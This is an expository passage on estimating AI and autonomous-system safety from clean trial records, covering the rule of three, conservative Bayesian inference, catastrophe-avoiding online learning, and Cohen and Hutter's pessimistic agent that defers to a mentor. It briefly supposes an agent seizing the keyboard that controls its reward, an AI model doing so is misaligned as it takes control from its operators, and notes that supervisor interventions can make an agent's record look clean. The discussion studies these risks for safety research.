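As the section on rates showed, n independent trials without a failure put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe. After 30 such operations, the upper bound on the complication rate is still about 10%.

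After 1,000 clean trials the bound is 0.3%, and a failure rate that high would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. So the harm still possible after a clean record depends on how much use follows. If n clean trials are followed by gn uses, the bound on the expected number of failures in those uses is 3/n × gn = 3g, whatever n is.

| Clean trials so far | Uses in the next stage | Upper bound on expected failures |
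|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |

The bound on expected harm stays constant if use grows in proportion to the record, and rises if use grows faster, even though the bound on the failure rate keeps falling. To keep the bound on harm at 0.03 failures per stage, a designer would have to limit each stage to 1% of the record so far, and would need about 230 stages to make the record ten times longer.

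A system that stops at its first failure can do much better than the bound. At a failure rate of 0.3%, the first failure comes after about 333 uses on average, and stopping there would avoid almost all of the 3,000. This works only if someone notices the failure immediately and can stop every copy of the system. It wouldn't help with a drug whose side effects take years to appear.

Road testing shows how much experience the rule can require. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove they are safe. In 2013, American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.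 A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence.

Counting a more common event can give an answer sooner. In a mailing list reply, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) pointed out that about a million miles would be enough if crashes of any kind were counted, and that seat belts and air bags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal. The argument assumes that a self-driving car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. A car that crashes rarely but at full speed would pass a test that counts crashes even though it would fail one that counts deaths.

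### Adding what was known before the trials

The rule of three uses only the trial results. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that people should instead put everything they know into a prior, and that an upper bound chosen for caution can backfire in later calculations. Suppose a hospital is choosing between an old technique known to fail 0.2% of the time and a new one with no failures in 1,000 operations. If it uses the rule's upper bound of 0.3% as its estimate of the new technique's failure rate, it keeps the old one, although a uniform prior would put the new one's average failure rate at 0.1%.

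When the data contain no failures, the prior has a large effect on the answer. The Jeffreys prior, another standard "uninformative" prior, gives an average of 0.05%, half as much. In conservative Bayesian inference, people therefore state only a few beliefs that they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, apply it to Kalra and Paddock's problem. The manufacturer aims for a car 100 times safer than a human driver. Before any road tests, an assessor believes with probability θ that the car meets this goal, for example because engineers have verified a simple backup system that can bring it to a stop. Let ε be the death rate per mile at the goal and p the human rate. The least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of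 exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p, where a bad car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1 in the car's favour. If θ is 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1, so the clean miles have to roughly double them. If θ is 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the clean miles have to multiply them by 171.

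| Confidence before testing (θ) | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles thus correspond to an assessor who starts out almost evenly divided. An assessor with a strong prior needs about three quarters less driving, but has to justify that prior with other evidence. No amount of driving can support a claim that the car is better than the goal ε, because the assessor has no stated belief about rates below it.

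The same reasoning can justify gradual expansion. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new aircraft, which might make 1,000 test flights before certification and 100 million or more in its lifetime. The test flights can't support a prediction for the whole lifetime, but they may support one for six months of flying with a small fleet. Those six months then support a prediction for a larger fleet, and so on. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose a method of this kind for keeping the risk acceptable during a roll-out.

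The method depends on assigning some prior probability to the system having no dangerous faults. Suppose this probability is 90%, and we make the worst possible assumption about the other 10%. The table compares the resulting chance that a clean record continues with the chance under a uniform prior over failure rates.

| Length of the next stage | Uniform prior | 90% belief in no faults, worst case |
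|---|---|---|
| As long as the record | 50% | at least 97% |
| Ten times the record | 9% | at least 93% |
| Unlimited | 0% | at least 90% |

These figures depend only on the ratio of future use to past use, not on the length of the record. Again, doubling use at each stage keeps the risk per stage constant instead of reducing it. If the system does have a fault, the people who use it in the later stages will find it.

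### When clean trials count for less

All these calculations assume independent trials of an unchanged system in unchanged conditions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software tested. Strictly speaking, then, an agent that updates itself after every batch of data resets n to 0 each time, unless someone can argue that the update made nothing worse.

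Past experience also counts for less when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's record in one area should raise confidence in the car in another area, expected to be slightly easier. With 200 clean scenarios in the new area, conservative confidence was 84.4% without any earlier record and about 89.9% with 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area. Beyond that, more scenarios from the old area could add almost nothing.

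Correlation between trials matters especially for rare failures. Suppose each trial repeats the previous result with probability 0.9 and is otherwise a fresh draw. Then 1,000 clean trials contain only about 100 fresh draws, and the bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.3%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to correlated trials.

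The record may also lack details needed to judge an agent's safety. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to override a car's driving software. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarse log would record only four failures of unknown type. They find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even if the assessor tries to use them cautiously. They also point out that when the monitor brakes and nothing happens, this doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so an assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. The same reconstruction is needed for an agent whose supervisor steps in before a mistake does any harm, because these interventions make the agent's record look clean.

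### Why averages and ordinary regret mislead

Most learning algorithms are designed to make regret grow more slowly than time, so that the average regret per round falls to zero. This goal is sensible if the agent can make up for each mistake later. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study the case where it can't. They treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run.

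The difference is large even for an agent that keeps getting safer. Suppose its risk of a fatal mistake falls in one of three ways, starting from round 2.

| Risk in round t | Average risk over a million rounds | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√t | 0.2% | practically zero |
| 1/t | 0.0013% | one in a million |
| 1/t² | 0.00006% | 50% |

In all three cases the average risk goes to zero, so an agent judged by averages would pass. But it has a nonzero chance of surviving forever only if the risks add up to a finite total, which requires them to fall faster than 1/t. A conservative bandit's budget has the same weakness as the average, because it lets good rounds offset a bad one.

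The agent can't find out which actions are fatal by trying them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. An optimist tries one and may end up in Hell, while a pessimist with a third, mediocre option would always take it and never reach Heaven. No schedule for the penalty helps, because by the time the agent observes the result of either action, it can't undo it. The agent needs information from outside its own trials, such as a prior, a safe policy, or a mentor (a human or known-safe policy to which it can hand a decision).

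### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine a prior with a mentor. Their agent is an idealized Bayesian that has a list of possible models of the world and another of possible models of the mentor, both of which may be infinite. A world-model can depend on the entire history, so states need never repeat. The agent discounts future rewards and scales values to lie between 0 and 1. In each round the agent

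1. ranks the world-models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until together they hold more than a share β of the posterior;
2. gives each policy the lowest value that any of these models predicts for it, and picks the policy for which this is highest, with a value of Y;
3. draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from the posterior, and calculates the value X of acting like that mentor in that world;
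4. draws a random positive number Z, for instance between 0 and 2, and asks the mentor to act if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

For example, suppose the agent has four world-models and two plans.

| World-model | Posterior | Value of new plan | Value of familiar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
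| 4 | 4% | 0 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.95, the agent considers the first three models and chooses the new plan, which is worth 0.7 against 0.5 for the familiar one. With β = 0.97, it also considers the fourth model, which predicts disaster for the new plan, so it chooses the familiar one. If it then draws a mentor whose policy would be worth 0.6, it asks for help only if Z is below 0.1, which has a 5% chance. This agent discards the least probable models, whatever they predict, and uses the worst of the rest, unlike an agent that acts on a low quantile of the posterior.

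Cohen and Hutter prove three results, on the assumption that the true world and the true mentor are both on the agent's lists:

- In the long run, the value of the agent's policy is at least as high as the mentor's.
- The probability of asking the mentor goes to zero.
- For any event in a suitable class that has never happened, a β close enough to 1 makes it very likely that the agent will never be the one to cause it first, at any point in its lifetime.

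The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time at any β.

### How β must be chosen, and why the guarantee lasts

The proof of the third result relies on a twin of the true model. Let E be an event such as a particular catastrophe. The twin makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Data from before E therefore can't change the two models' relative probability. If the twin started with a thousandth of the true model's probability, it still has a thousandth after a billion rounds without E.

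While the twin is among the models the agent considers, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either picks something else or, if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor. Designers need a class of models rich enough to contain the twin, but they don't have to describe E or even think of it.

The twin could drop out if bad luck made the true model itself look improbable. But the inverse of the true model's posterior probability behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, since its expected next value equals its present one. A gambler in such a game has at most a 1/c chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by c. The true model's probability therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value. This covers every round at once, so the guarantee doesn't wear out as the agent gets older. The final bound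 is

chance that the agent ever causes E first ≤ (1 − β) / (c_E × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c_E is the twin's probability relative to it.

If w is 1%, c_E is 0.001 and the designer will accept a 1% chance of failure, β has to be 0.9999999. More complicated events need an even higher β. If the prior halves a model's probability for each extra bit in its description, as is common for agents of this type, c_E is about one in a million for an event that takes 20 bits to describe and about 10⁻³⁰ for a 100-bit event. So under the theorem, each event in the class has a suitable β, but no single β below 1 gives the same assurance for all of them.

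β stays fixed for the agent's whole life, yet its caution about ordinary actions fades. To see why, add to the agent's list a "doomsday" model for every future round N, in which all reward stops at N whatever the agent does. Each of these models faces a test when its round comes, and fails. Let their probabilities be 0.01/N² relative to the true model, so that after t rounds the survivors have a total of about 0.01/t. With β = 0.95 the agent ignores them from the start. With β = 0.9999999 it has to consider them for about 100,000 rounds, during which every policy has a worst-case value of about zero and the mentor makes the decisions. After that the agent acts by itself. The twin, by contrast, never faces a test, because its prediction differs only after E.

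Unlike the 3/n bound, Cohen and Hutter's theorem protects against actions that break a precedent. If the mentor drives a car and accepts a one-in-a-million risk of a crash on each trip, the agent may learn to accept the same risk. Once the mentor has caused an event, the theorem no longer protects against it, so the size of the record still matters for risks like these.

### Objections and replies

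The agent's list of models has to include the true one, or the agent can become certain of something false. Cohen and Hutter reply that the list can include every model that a computer program could approximate, which would make the assumption harmless. But nobody can compute a posterior over such a list, and Cohen and Hutter accept that the agent is practical only when its list is very simple. They hope that tractable approximations will keep the agent's properties.

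Cohen's later post *Safety cases for Pessimism* suggests such an approximation. One network, the adversary, learns a world model that predicts rewards as low as possible while fitting the data almost as well as the best available model. The agent trains inside the adversary's world. The post does not specify how the limit on misfit should change with the amount of data, although this determines how fast caution fades. For example, if misfit is measured by log-likelihood and an action has averaged 0.60, an adversary allowed to exceed the best model's total loss by 3 can predict a value of 0.50 for that action until about n = 150, as with the standard penalty. If the allowance is instead 0.021 per observation, the adversary can keep predicting 0.50 however much data the agent collects.

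A more basic worry is that the β needed for safety might leave the agent useless. In a 2020 forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be once it is pessimistic enough to be safe. In the comments, Rohin Shah compares the proposal with penalties on an agent's impact. He doubts that a method that knows nothing about human values can both rule out every catastrophe and remain useful enough to replace other techniques, though he thinks avoiding drastic actions in new situations is an underrated goal.

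There are several replies, of uneven strength:

- The mentor could act alone for a long time at first, which would raise the true model's probability before the agent takes over. If w rose from 1% to 50%, the β in the example would fall from 0.9999999 to 0.999995. But this phase can't rule out models that differ from the true one only in situations the mentor never enters, so w may stay small.
- Cohen and Hutter argue that humans often miss patterns that are 99% certain given what they have seen, so an agent with β = 0.99 could still outperform them. That may be true, but the formal guarantee needs a β much closer to 1.
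- A lower β might be enough for some important dangers. Suppose the agent considers two explanations of its reward: that it depends on how satisfied the operators are, or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. Seizing the keyboard looks excellent under the second explanation and terrible under the first. The agent will leave the keyboard alone as long as the first is probable enough to be among the models it considers. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as informal.
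- *Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes being pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as whether a statement is a lie, and neutral about the rest. This would make the agent more useful, but it also means that designers must again list the harms they fear, which the original agent was meant to avoid.

Cohen adds that an overly pessimistic agent at least fails gracefully. This is true only if the mentor is available to take over, since a surgical robot that stops mid-operation can do serious harm.

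### How often the agent has to ask

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero, but not how fast. If it fell as 1/ln t, then after a million rounds the agent would still ask about 7% of the time. Their result about reward compares the agent with the mentor starting from wherever the agent has ended up. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out that this kind of comparison counts an agent already in Hell as successful, because nobody could do better from there. The guarantee about unprecedented events has to rule that case out separately.

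Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a true regret bound in a world with traps and no resets by letting the agent occasionally delegate an action to an advisor. It covers a finite number of possible MDPs, each with finitely many states. The bound grows in proportion to the number of states, so it is of little use to an agent that never sees the same state twice. The paper assumes little about the advisor. In an earlier version, where the agent couldn't observe its reward, regret grew as T^(2/3) over T rounds, but the advisor had to be more likely to choose the best action than any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* requires only that the advisor avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes choose a nearly optimal one, and the agent can then end up better than its advisor.

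Plaut, Zhu and Russell allow infinitely many situations and first prove that, even with a perfectly safe mentor, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section is no help in the others. For example, with 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, the agent gets advice about at most a tenth of the sections. It guesses in the rest and is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. If each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is about 1 in 77,000.

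The agent can overcome this problem if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in the ordinary way, and if advice about one situation is nearly right for similar ones. The agent then mostly follows its own prediction of what the mentor would do. It occasionally asks the mentor at random, which improves its predictions and keeps the number of mistakes low. It also always asks when the situation is too far from any in which it has seen the mentor take the predicted action, which keeps each mistake small.

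In the 2025 version, which also covers MDPs with irreversible actions, the distance limit is T^(−1/(n+1)), where n is now the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension and a million rounds, the limit is 0.001. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 32 mistakes, each with an added risk of at most 0.001, so the total added risk is about 3%. It asks about 32,000 questions, which is also about 3% of the rounds. In general both the added risk and the share of rounds with a question fall as

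T^(−1/(2n+2)).

| Dimensions n | Share of rounds with a question, T = 1,000,000 | Rounds needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

With the 2024 algorithm, the agent asks for help more often, in about 10% of a million rounds with one dimension, but the added risk is about 1%. Plaut and colleagues believe the 2025 result is the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown world with infinitely many states, where some mistakes are irreversible. The rates are worst-case limits, and real situations may vary in far fewer ways than their descriptions suggest. But these rates are still much slower than the 1/√n rate at which an ordinary penalty shrinks. An agent that must avoid irreversible harm in a complicated world may need help for most of the time it operates.

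All of these guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. An agent that becomes nearly as safe as a careless mentor will eventually cause a catastrophe too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor for a high-stakes task is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for that task.
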